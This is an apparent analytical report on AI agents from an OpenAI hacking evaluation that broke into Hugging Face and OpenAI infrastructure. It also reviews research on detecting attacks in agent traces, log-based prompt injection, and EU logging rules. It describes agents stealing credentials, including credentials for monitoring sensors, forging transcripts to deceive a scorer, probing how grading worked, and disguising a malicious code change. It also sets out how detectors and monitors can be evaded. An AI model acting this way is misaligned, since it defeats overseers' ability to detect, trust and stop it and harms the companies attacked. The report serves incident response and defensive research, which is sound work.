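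OpenAI's report lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole time its agents were inside Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and some of those agents ran on a different model from the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The monitoring tool raised that alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI reports no attempt to switch the sensors off, but an intruder with those credentials might have been able to interfere with the records responders were relying on.

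### How the companies linked their cases

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system and said the model behind it was unknown. The post listed no network addresses, account names or file hashes that another company could have searched for in its own logs.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates this contact to 16 July. Whichever date is right, the companies were in touch at least three days before they recognised the connection. *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026), published on 20 July, still reported only Hugging Face's account of an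 "AI agent framework".

The link emerged from OpenAI's investigation of its own infrastructure. Responders found that agents had stored files in an account on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The account belonged to somebody else, and its credentials had leaked online. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. It also recognised two other details.

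| Match | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Found among the agents' stored files | Two already replaced after the intrusion | The same thief, or two thieves with the same credentials |
| Hostname | The name of OpenAI's own Artifactory server | Present in the investigation | Activity that involved OpenAI's internal network |
| Outside account | Used by the agents to store files | Present in the investigation | The same storage place |

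The credentials alone would have left some doubt, since stolen credentials circulate and the agents had found other credentials in public places. The hostname is probably the strongest match, because an unrelated attacker would have little reason to use the name of an internal OpenAI server. The three matches together made coincidence unlikely. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

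The companies made this connection without a shared trace ID. OpenTelemetry would not have supplied one, because the agents were sending their own requests through other companies' services. The investigators had to rely on things the agents reused. They also needed somebody to make contact, which OpenAI did on 20 July, though its purpose was to get credentials cancelled.

Neither company has said when Hugging Face first noticed OpenAI's hostname. If it was already in Hugging Face's notes on 17 July, asking about it during the first contact could have saved three days. By then the agents had lost their access to Hugging Face, but they were still active at OpenAI.

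### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Elastic dates Hugging Face's technical timeline to 27 July. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the attacker and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Most of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face's systems. The agents had taken over a sandbox that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as their base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while it was trying to stop the intrusion.

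Investigators matched these logs with Hugging Face's own records from its dataset processors and public interface. The sandbox logs showed the commands, and the platform logs helped to establish what the commands had done. The retailer needs the same two records, of execution and effect, for a refused email, but Hugging Face had no guarantee of getting the sandbox logs. If the agents had wiped the sandbox before Hugging Face reached it, the timeline would have been much less detailed.

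The total counts only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, so the true number may be higher. It also includes work that took place elsewhere. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the technology company noze, gives 3,779 actions for 9 July and 1,135 for 10 July. OpenAI dates the first leak from a Hugging Face production worker to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so more than a quarter of the actions came before the agents were inside Hugging Face. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

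Investigators could not read all of the logs directly because the agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after reproducing the agents' key. A SOC that had stopped after the ordinary search would have replaced only the credentials it found and left the others usable.

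Hugging Face relied on routine records to determine what the agents had not done. The agents read an internal database, but Hugging Face ruled out a bulk copy using network flow logs, which record how much data passes between computers. A company that had dropped those logs to save money could not have checked this. Hugging Face also compared its published packages with their expected hashes and found no changes.

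Hugging Face's records were weaker on who the attacker was and what it wanted. In its summary, Hugging Face refers to "the agent" in the singular and infers that it wanted to steal the test solutions. OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions. Independent reviewers who read the agents' reasoning found about 700 agents and concluded that most of them were looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked. Many were already confident that their own task had no legitimate solution. When a dataset holds both solutions and evidence about scoring, the server's records of access to it look the same whichever one the intruder wants.

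### Models on the defenders' side

Hugging Face says AI also found the intrusion. Its detection system uses an LLM to separate likely attacks from daily noise in security alerts, and the connection between several of those alerts revealed the compromise. Hugging Face doesn't give the system's false alarm rate or say how long it took a person to act on the first relevant alert.

During the investigation, Hugging Face first sent the attack data to leading models through their makers' commercial services. The services refused to process it because it contained real attack commands and stolen credentials, and their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

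Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The model helped decode the agents' messages, build the timeline and list the credentials the agents had touched. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Using its own servers also kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises responders not to assume their tools will work on real attack material. Tests need realistic attack data, because harmless sample logs would not trigger the filters. However, a large model needs expensive hardware, and the SOC has to keep it ready for an incident that may never happen. Running the model locally also does not protect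 it from instructions planted in the logs it reads.

The reviewers at OpenAI had the same difficulty when they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the agents' records. The model's hacking filters interfered until OpenAI gave the reviewers a version without them. Hugging Face had no such arrangement with the companies whose models it tried.

### The volume of the agents' records

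OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

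The part of Artifactory that held the board contained about 20 million files and directories. Around 1.2 million of these were part of the agents' communication, and most were fragments of larger files. After reassembly, the reviewers had about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. At ten seconds per message, an analyst would need 175 hours to read the messages alone.

The reviewers also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions. Many ran to several million tokens, so the reviewers had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free processing over six days. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the reviewers could check only parts of it.

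Some of the analysis was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. An agent in the attack also used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code, with a harmless-looking description, and the AI agent that summarised this did not make clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues warn that such summaries may have made the attackers look better than they were, and say they can't rule out deliberate deception by the model.

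*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". METR's figures support this, but they can't be compared directly with Hugging Face's 17,600, because a message on the board is not an attack and one command on a server may follow dozens of messages.

### Transcripts that were partly false

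A more basic weakness was that agents could alter some of the transcripts. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to make a transcript show one command while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to return "SPOOFTEST".

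The forgeries the reviewers found were small tests and easy to spot. The reviewers can't rule out better ones, which would be harder to find, but they think large-scale forgery is unlikely because they would have expected to see intermediate attempts. The preparation for each forgery they found was also still visible in the transcript.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both accounts can be true if the monitors read a separate log, or if OpenAI was describing attempts during training. OpenAI doesn't say which, and the reviewers had not seen its report before publication.

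Some of the agents' containers had also been reset, which removed recent activity from the transcripts. The transcripts had only an approximate start and end time, with no time for each action. The reviewers estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had found exact times. The estimates are good enough to place an action in the right part of the day, but not to reliably match one command with one entry in Hugging Face's logs when hundreds of agents were active at once.

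### Whether telemetry was missing

Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* offers one explanation, which is that defenders could not see enough of what the agents were doing. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI. Before the incident, its monitoring of models' written reasoning focused on staff who used coding agents and gave less attention to research workloads such as ExploitGym. OpenAI claims its current reasoning monitor would have noticed the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

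The claim is plausible. If the breach began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the page would have needed to go out before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the main message board had been running for more than a day. The agents' reasoning was also unusually open. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which a fairly simple monitor could have flagged.

But OpenAI publishes no test to support the claim. It doesn't identify the activity that would have triggered the page, or say how many other pages the monitor would have sent that week. Agents in a hacking test routinely write about attacks, which could trigger many false alarms. OpenAI also used hindsight to improve its searches of past records for this kind of behaviour. If the monitor benefited from the same work, the comparison overstates its performance.

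The monitor also depends on agents writing their plans down honestly. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tried to falsify records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. The reviewers don't know why. A model might behave differently if it expected a monitor to read its reasoning.

The other explanation is that the signals existed and people failed to escalate or connect them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The 27 June alert is the clearest example, because it reached people who understood the activity and let it continue. They would have learned much the same from a reasoning monitor's alert, and without a different rule about when to stop an evaluation, they might have made the same decision.

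Hugging Face's account supports the same conclusion. According to noze, its timeline acknowledges that several security products, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their severity or connected them in time. This seems to contradict the earlier disclosure, which says that connecting alerts revealed the compromise. The most likely explanation is that the alerts were connected late. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion happened mostly over a weekend, so slow weekend paging was probably part of the problem, although Hugging Face doesn't say so directly.

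The second explanation fits more of the evidence, and both companies admitted to it even though doing so somewhat damaged their reputations. It accounts for the alerts at OpenAI in June and early July and for the signals at Hugging Face. It explains less about 8 to 13 July at OpenAI, when there was apparently no alert to escalate. Most of the records existed even then, however. OpenAI had stored the transcripts and the message board, but nobody read them at the time, and the reviewers read them later.

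The telemetry also had gaps. Some times were missing, some activity was lost in resets, and Hugging Face had no log of its own for what happened on the Modal sandbox. These gaps made the reconstruction slower and less certain, but there is little sign that they prevented detection. Collecting more data would not have helped much unless a person or program had been assigned to read it and had the authority to stop the test.

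### What independent reviewers could check

The METR review is valuable because it did not rely on OpenAI's summary of the transcripts. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. To test whether the data was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because some transcripts had gaps, the set contained only a little over 90% of that activity.

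However, OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The table compares the main claims about the incident with what the reviewers could check.

| Claim | Source | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack | Wijk and colleagues | Their own count, with heavy use of AI analysis |
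| The transcripts were unredacted | OpenAI | They noticed no sign of redaction |
| Responders reached the stated conclusions after each alert | OpenAI | None, because the response was outside their remit |
| The current monitor would have paged staff more than a day earlier | OpenAI | None |
| The agents' technical steps inside Hugging Face | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Limited, because they relied partly on both companies' timelines |

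The unchecked claims matter most for deciding between the two explanations. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI, and the report doesn't identify which findings it validated. noze pointed out in July that Hugging Face's timeline still had no outside forensic confirmation. The two companies' accounts agree on the main events, though, and each company had evidence that could have contradicted the other's account.

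The reviewers could not run the research model that drove most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each set of data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that any removal important to their conclusions is noted. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search training data. In this case, METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts.

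By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the systems around the message board, so they could have deleted or changed messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely because the deletion attempts they saw had failed, but they couldn't check because they had no transcripts from 19 July.

### What OpenAI changed in its monitoring

OpenAI's report describes its changes as of late August, when several were unfinished. The largest extends the reasoning monitor, which now covers training and evaluation of the leading models as well as coding agents that staff use. OpenAI aims to include every workload in which a model has tools. The monitor examines reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around security controls.

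OpenAI also now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags worrying activity, and it pages somebody at any hour for the most serious alerts. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the agents were communicating and reaching other systems, so a comparable page today should lead to a pause. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

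Other changes deal with records that do not depend on what a model writes. OpenAI is setting a common minimum for monitoring accounts, networks and administrative actions across its research systems. It is adding sensors to the machines that run agents, which could reveal a command that a falsified transcript conceals. It is also placing decoys that should set off an alarm when an intruder touches them, and automatically testing whether its controls still work. Because agents obtained sensor credentials on 19 July, OpenAI will also have to prevent agents from accessing those sensors.

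A new escalation procedure is meant to prevent a repeat of early July, when one group knew about the message board but the leaders did not. Under the procedure, unauthorised communication between agents will be a possible reason to escalate. The procedure will also specify which teams must take part and who may halt a test. OpenAI does not report how often the monitor has paged anyone or how many pages were false. There could be many false pages in an evaluation where the agents' task is to attack software.

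Most of these changes help OpenAI notice its own agents. They do less for a company in Hugging Face's position, which would still find unfamiliar commands on its servers and have no direct way to learn who was responsible. OpenAI's plan includes notifying affected companies, but it can do so only after it has recognised the attack.

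## Detecting attacks in agent traces: what experiments show

OpenAI had stored its agents' transcripts in July, but nobody read them until afterwards. A company with thousands of agent runs a day can't have people read them all, so a program has to pick out the few that deserve attention. It can apply fixed rules, compare each run with the agent's usual sequence of actions, or build a graph that shows how data moved from its source to an action. Researchers have tested only some of the designs they propose for these methods.

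Suppose the retailer has no rule yet against sending customer files outside the company, so the planted note succeeds. Suppose also that the support agent legitimately uses email to reply to customers after looking up their addresses.

| Step | Normal summary | Normal reply | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the complaints | Search the complaints | Search the complaints, which returns the planted note |
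| 2 | Write the summary | `find_customer` | `send_email` to an outside address, with a customer's file |
| 3 | | `send_email` to the customer | Write the summary |

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule tests the fields of an event. For the retailer, it might be:

```
tool = "send_email"
and attachment.class = "customer-file"
and recipient.domain not in approved_domains
```

The rule matches the second step of the attack and neither of the normal runs. It needs the recipient and the attachment, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default. It would also miss a close variant in which the note tells the agent to paste the file's text into the message, because there would be no attachment to test.

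AgentTrace, the framework from AlSayyad and colleagues, could supply some of these fields. It wraps an agent's functions and writes one event when a function starts and another when it finishes or fails. The events contain a summary of the arguments, so the rule would work only if the summary kept the recipient. AlSayyad and colleagues call the overhead low but give no measurements, and they don't test whether anyone can detect an attack from the logs.

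Rules can also depend on earlier events. The retailer might set an alert for any customer file that leaves the company without prior approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a November 2026 paper by two authors at Google, cites a study that tested such rules on recorded agent runs. The rules caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included times, so the rules could do little more than flag every risky type of action.

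The Google paper's experiment compared four kinds of record on 240 runs, half of which had a planted fault. The six kinds of fault included an injected instruction with a forged source label, an approval that the agent reused after undoing its work, and a user's restriction that disappeared when the agent shortened its history.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
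|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry AI spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The agent's software writes a transfer record whenever it moves information between the prompt, the history, long-term memory and the outside world. Each record includes the information's source, a trust label and any approval in force. Writing a record took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the type of transfer, and the average record was 524 bytes. Those times exclude any check that needs a model call.

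The comparison favours the transfer records, because the same authors chose the faults and designed the fields that reveal them. A log that doesn't count how often an agent has used an approval can't show that the agent used it twice. The high false alarm rate for OpenTelemetry spans still shows that a missing field can cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. Those spans had no lasting record of approvals, so the detector flagged privileged actions that somebody had approved.

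### Comparison with the usual sequence

A second kind of detector learns what an agent normally does, so it needs no list of forbidden actions. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (*TraceAegis*, 2025) built one that uses only tool calls and their results, which a gateway can log without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

TraceAegis arranges the tools in levels according to the order in which normal runs use them. Tools on the same level can appear in any order. For example, one test agent, which directs patients to hospital departments, may look up orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. TraceAegis splits such a run into two short sequences, one for each department, so it doesn't have to learn every possible combination. An LLM then summarises the conditions for each sequence, such as knee or arm pain for orthopaedics. TraceAegis checks a new run's order first, then checks the conditions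 if the order is familiar.

It would learn from the retailer's normal runs that `find_customer` comes before `send_email`. The attack goes straight from the search to the email, so it fails the first check. A better-informed attacker could use the note to tell the agent to call `find_customer` first. The order would then look normal, but the second check could catch that the recipient differs from the address `find_customer` returned.

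Liu and colleagues tested the hospital agent and a purchasing agent, collecting 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar, malicious sequence, and half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content. The baseline was an LLM that judged the runs without TraceAegis. The table gives the results for the two models that performed best with TraceAegis.

| Agent and model | Detected: model alone | Detected: TraceAegis | False alarms: model alone | False alarms: TraceAegis |
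|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |

Liu and colleagues don't publish false alarm rates, so the rates in the table are calculated from their other scores, which are consistent with a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. TraceAegis detected many more anomalies than the models alone, but it also raised more false alarms in three of the four comparisons. The false alarm rate also depended on the model used. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis flagged about 36% of the hospital agent's normal runs.

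Many of the anomalies in TraceAegis's tests are not attacks in the usual sense. In one type, the agent sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry, which a security operations center would probably treat as a software fault. In the purchasing test, TraceAegis with either of the two best models found all 150 anomalies with an unfamiliar sequence but only 130 of the 150 with a familiar one, so an attacker who imitates the usual sequence has a better chance of going undetected.

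Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a working agent at a technology company, where an internal team staged the attacks. In one, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before finishing its checks. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences. The results don't include how many of the company's ordinary runs it flagged or what it cost to run.

Like a SIEM baseline, TraceAegis can learn an undetected attack as normal. It is designed to add relationships from new data but never remove those it has learned, so the mistake lasts until somebody rebuilds the model of the agent's behaviour. Conversely, when the retailer adds a new tool, every run that uses it will look abnormal at first.

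*BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) compares a run with the agent's own plan, so it doesn't need history. The platform lists tools that the agent used without planning to, and tools that it planned to use but didn't. If the support agent had planned only a search and a summary, `send_email` would appear as unplanned. But the comparison is useful only if the agent makes its plan before reading the note, because an agent that revises its plan afterwards may add the email to it.

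Toruk's benchmark doesn't test the plan comparison on attacks. It measures how often four models correctly complete 2,057 tasks. The closest test is a set of 154 tasks in which a model decides whether a retrieved passage is safe to use, and the models were right 82% to 92% of the time. Those results measure the models' own judgement, so the plan comparison's detection and false alarm rates remain unknown.

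### Graphs from source to action

TraceAegis might reveal that the email was unusual, but the SOC would still have to find the note. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, propose a graph called Agent-BOM that connects the two. It has nodes for lasting parts of the system, such as tools and memory, and for passing states, such as the agent's context and decisions. Its edges record which node influenced, called or wrote to another. For the attack, one path might look like this:

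```
planted note (public form, untrusted)
└─ agent's context
   └─ decision to send an email
      └─ send_email (outside address, customer's file)
         └─ message sent
```

An audit rule in Agent-BOM has a starting point, a backward search, a forward search and a set of conditions. The rule for tool misuse starts at the tool call. It searches backwards for the source of the decision and finds the note, and it searches forwards for an effect and finds the sent message. It reports misuse if untrusted content influenced the call, the arguments are dangerous, and the effect went beyond the user's task.

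The edge from the note to the decision is the difficult one to establish, because the prompt also contained four other passages and the employee's request. If the graph links every passage to every later action, even a normal reply to a customer will have an untrusted source, since complaints come from the public. Almost every run would then meet the condition about untrusted influence. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar problem with trust labels, where one untrusted item can mark a whole summary as untrusted. It suggests that agents summarise trusted and untrusted material separately. The retailer could also check which passage contains the recipient's address, though this would miss a disguised address.

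Li and colleagues built a plugin for OpenClaw, an agent program that can run commands, keep memories and send email. They staged four attack scenarios covering ten agent risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. In one scenario, the agent saved a command to delete its workspace because the attacker had presented it as a maintenance rule. In a later session, the agent retrieved the command and ran it. The plugin's graph connected the two sessions. A search limited to the second session would have missed that connection.

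These are case studies of known attacks. Li and colleagues report no results from harmless runs, so the false alarm rate is unknown, and four scenarios are too few to estimate a detection rate. They also acknowledge that missing records can leave a path incomplete and that the method doesn't guarantee complete detection.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the retailer's applications handle 100,000 prompts a day, 10 of which are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts.

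- Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each one, the alarms take about 84 hours of work a day.

In a laboratory test on 300 attacks and 300 harmless prompts, the same detector would raise 285 real alarms and 3 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct. Its error rates are the same at the retailer, but harmless prompts outnumber attacks there by about 10,000 to one. This imbalance makes a much larger share of its alarms false, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

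| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 49% |

Even catching every attack would help very little here, because it would add only one real alarm every two days and leave the false alarms unchanged. At the rates calculated for TraceAegis with its two best models, 100,000 normal runs would produce roughly 3,000 to 8,000 false alarms.

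A detector that raises no false alarms in a laboratory test may still raise many in use. The transfer records in the Google paper produced none in 120 harmless runs, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 2.5% would do the same about one time in twenty. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 2,500 per 100,000 runs.

### What a second record adds

A SOC can reduce the number of alerts by requiring two signs of trouble in the same request. Suppose the retailer adds a second detector that checks the tool server's log for unusual outgoing actions. It catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests, and the retailer raises an alert only when both detectors flag the same request.

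If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, the second flags only 1% of the first one's 1,000 false alarms, which leaves 10. The number of real alarms falls from 9.5 to about 8.6 because an attack now has to trigger both detectors, so about one more attack a day is missed. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are real.

Independence here means that a harmless request that sets off the first detector is no more likely than any other harmless request to set off the second. This is often untrue. For example, an employee might ask the agent to send a customer's file to the company's outside lawyers. Both the prompt and the email look like attempted theft because they contain the same unusual request. The result depends heavily on how often a harmless request sets off both detectors.

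| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second also flags | Real alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, if independent | 8.6 | 10 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 200 |
| 100% | 8.6 | 1,000 |

The figure of 8.6 also depends on the assumption that the attacks are independent, but an attack that makes no tool call can't trigger the second detector.

Two detectors are more likely to be independent if they read records from different software. Two rules that read the runtime's log will both fail if the runtime stops logging or an attacker falsifies its records. It is better to pair the gateway's record of prompts with the mail server's record of deliveries, or a coding agent's events with endpoint detection and response (EDR) data.

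The calculation also assumes that the SOC can match the two records exactly. The retailer's 100,000 requests average about 69 a minute. If the records share no identifier and the SOC matches them by the minute, there is a 50% chance that at least one of the 69 harmless requests in a given minute has triggered the second detector. About 500 of the first detector's 1,000 false alarms would then match by coincidence. With a shared trace ID, only 10 would match.

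### Logs that attackers can write to

Some companies have an LLM sort the alarms, as Hugging Face did before it found the July intrusion. The model then reads text that an attacker may have written. Web servers log the addresses that visitors request, storage services log file names, and error messages often repeat the input that caused them. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a provider should record such text faithfully, and that an attacker's words therefore reach every program that reads the log. Decoy files, which defenders set out to attract intruders, increase the risk if an intruder can write to them. Hashing the entries wouldn't help, because they contain the attacker's text from the start.

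An attacker can also put false data into the records. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their past success. An attacker sends false reports that a safe library failed and a malicious one worked, so the agent starts to recommend the malicious one. The paper suggests comparing the events that clients sent with those that arrived, and checking whether a single customer supplies most of the bad reports.

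Detectors that read agent traces can also be fooled by planted text. In the replay study that the Google paper cites, one planted line about the source of some text made a simple check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to match each tool result to the call that produced it and ignore any claim in the text about its source.

The most complete experiment concerns AI operations agents, which read telemetry to diagnose faults and then propose or carry out repairs. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues assumed an attacker whose only access was through a public website. The attacker sent requests that caused errors, and the application's telemetry copied text from those requests. That text gave a plausible but false explanation of the errors and proposed a harmful repair, such as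 installing an older version of a program that had a known flaw.

The researchers tested two kinds of agent with two models on three demonstration applications. Across 180 trials, the agents proposed the attacker's repair 90% of the time. Another LLM judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. Some agents made the false explanation more convincing by adding true details about the system, which could also mislead a person asked to approve the repair.

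For comparison, the researchers planted ten standard prompt injections in the easiest test setting, and none succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in more than half of those runs. The false explanations worked better because they appeared to help the agent with its task rather than telling it to abandon the task. They also got past three existing prompt injection detectors.

Pasquini and colleagues, who first released the work in 2025, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attack succeeded 96% of the time with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1, so current models may well resist it better. However, an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success.

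### Removing the attacker's text

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outside text from telemetry before the agent reads it. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a unique marker word through every public part of the application it can find. It then searches the telemetry for the marker to identify which fields an outsider can fill, and creates a template for each kind of entry. For example, if the marker appears in the error "User: MARKER is not registered", AIOpsShield treats the user name as untrusted and replaces it with a label in later errors of that kind.

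The defence blocked the attacks in the researchers' tests without much harm to the agents' diagnoses. But it can't protect a field that the marker never reached, and an LLM writes many of the templates, so the researchers recommend that people check them.

The defence assumes that an agent can do its job without reading what visitors typed. This is usually true when the agent is diagnosing a failing server, but a SOC investigating a prompt injection needs that text as evidence. If the retailer removed all outside text from the support agent's traces, a model sorting the alarms would be safe from the planted note but unable to recognise it.

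The retailer could use the defence selectively. A model that can block accounts or change settings would receive only cleaned fields, such as tool names, decisions and times. A separate model with no tools could read the full text and return a verdict from a fixed list. An analyst would read the text before acting on that verdict. The second model could still give a wrong verdict, but it couldn't act on the attacker's instructions.

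### How closely laboratory traces resemble a company's data

The experiments show which records help detection more reliably than they show how many alarms a company would get, because harmless activity in the tests is much simpler than in a company. The hospital agent follows a fixed procedure and averages fewer than five tool calls in a normal run. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls in an order that depends on the project, which would make many more legitimate runs look new. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that results apply to a particular combination of model and surrounding software, so an update to either could make a learned baseline out of date. It also says that its method needs wider tests on live systems.

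The laboratory records are also unusually complete. Liu and colleagues had every tool call and result, whereas a company may sample its traces, shorten the text or lose the connection between traces from two products. The planted telemetry experiment also differs from practice because its applications had no faults except the errors that the attacker caused, so the agents had no true explanation to weigh against the false one. This probably made the attack easier, although staff might have less time to question a proposed repair during a real outage.

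The tests were also small, with a few hundred harmless runs at most. To show with reasonable confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one harmless run in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. The retailer could collect that many in a day by running the detector on its own traffic without sending the alerts to analysts, then having somebody check the flagged runs. Measuring the detection rate is harder because real attacks are rare. Staff would have to plant test attacks, and the result would cover only the kinds of attack they had thought of.

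## Keeping the records: legal duties, privacy and cost

An analyst can read the planted note in the gateway's log only if the retailer recorded the text and kept it. Suppose the retailer operates in the European Union (EU). The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs of their AI systems, while EU data-protection law limits what any company may keep about people. The retailer must also pay for whatever it stores.

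### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties cover high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. According to the legal text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help with three tasks:

- finding situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights, or has changed substantially
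- monitoring by the provider once the system is on the market
- monitoring by the deployer while the system is in use

A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. If the retailer buys an agent that ranks job applicants, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer builds the agent for its own recruitment, it is both provider and deployer.

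| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can record these events |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The six-month minimum comes from the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. Companies must keep the logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, in particular data-protection law, can also change the period.

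The words "under its control" matter when an agent runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor may hold all the logs. In that case, the retailer has no logs to keep, and its SOC has to ask the vendor for evidence.

Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction to the recruitment agent in white text on a CV. Article 12 does not specify whether the log must contain the CV's text or only the fact that the agent ranked it.

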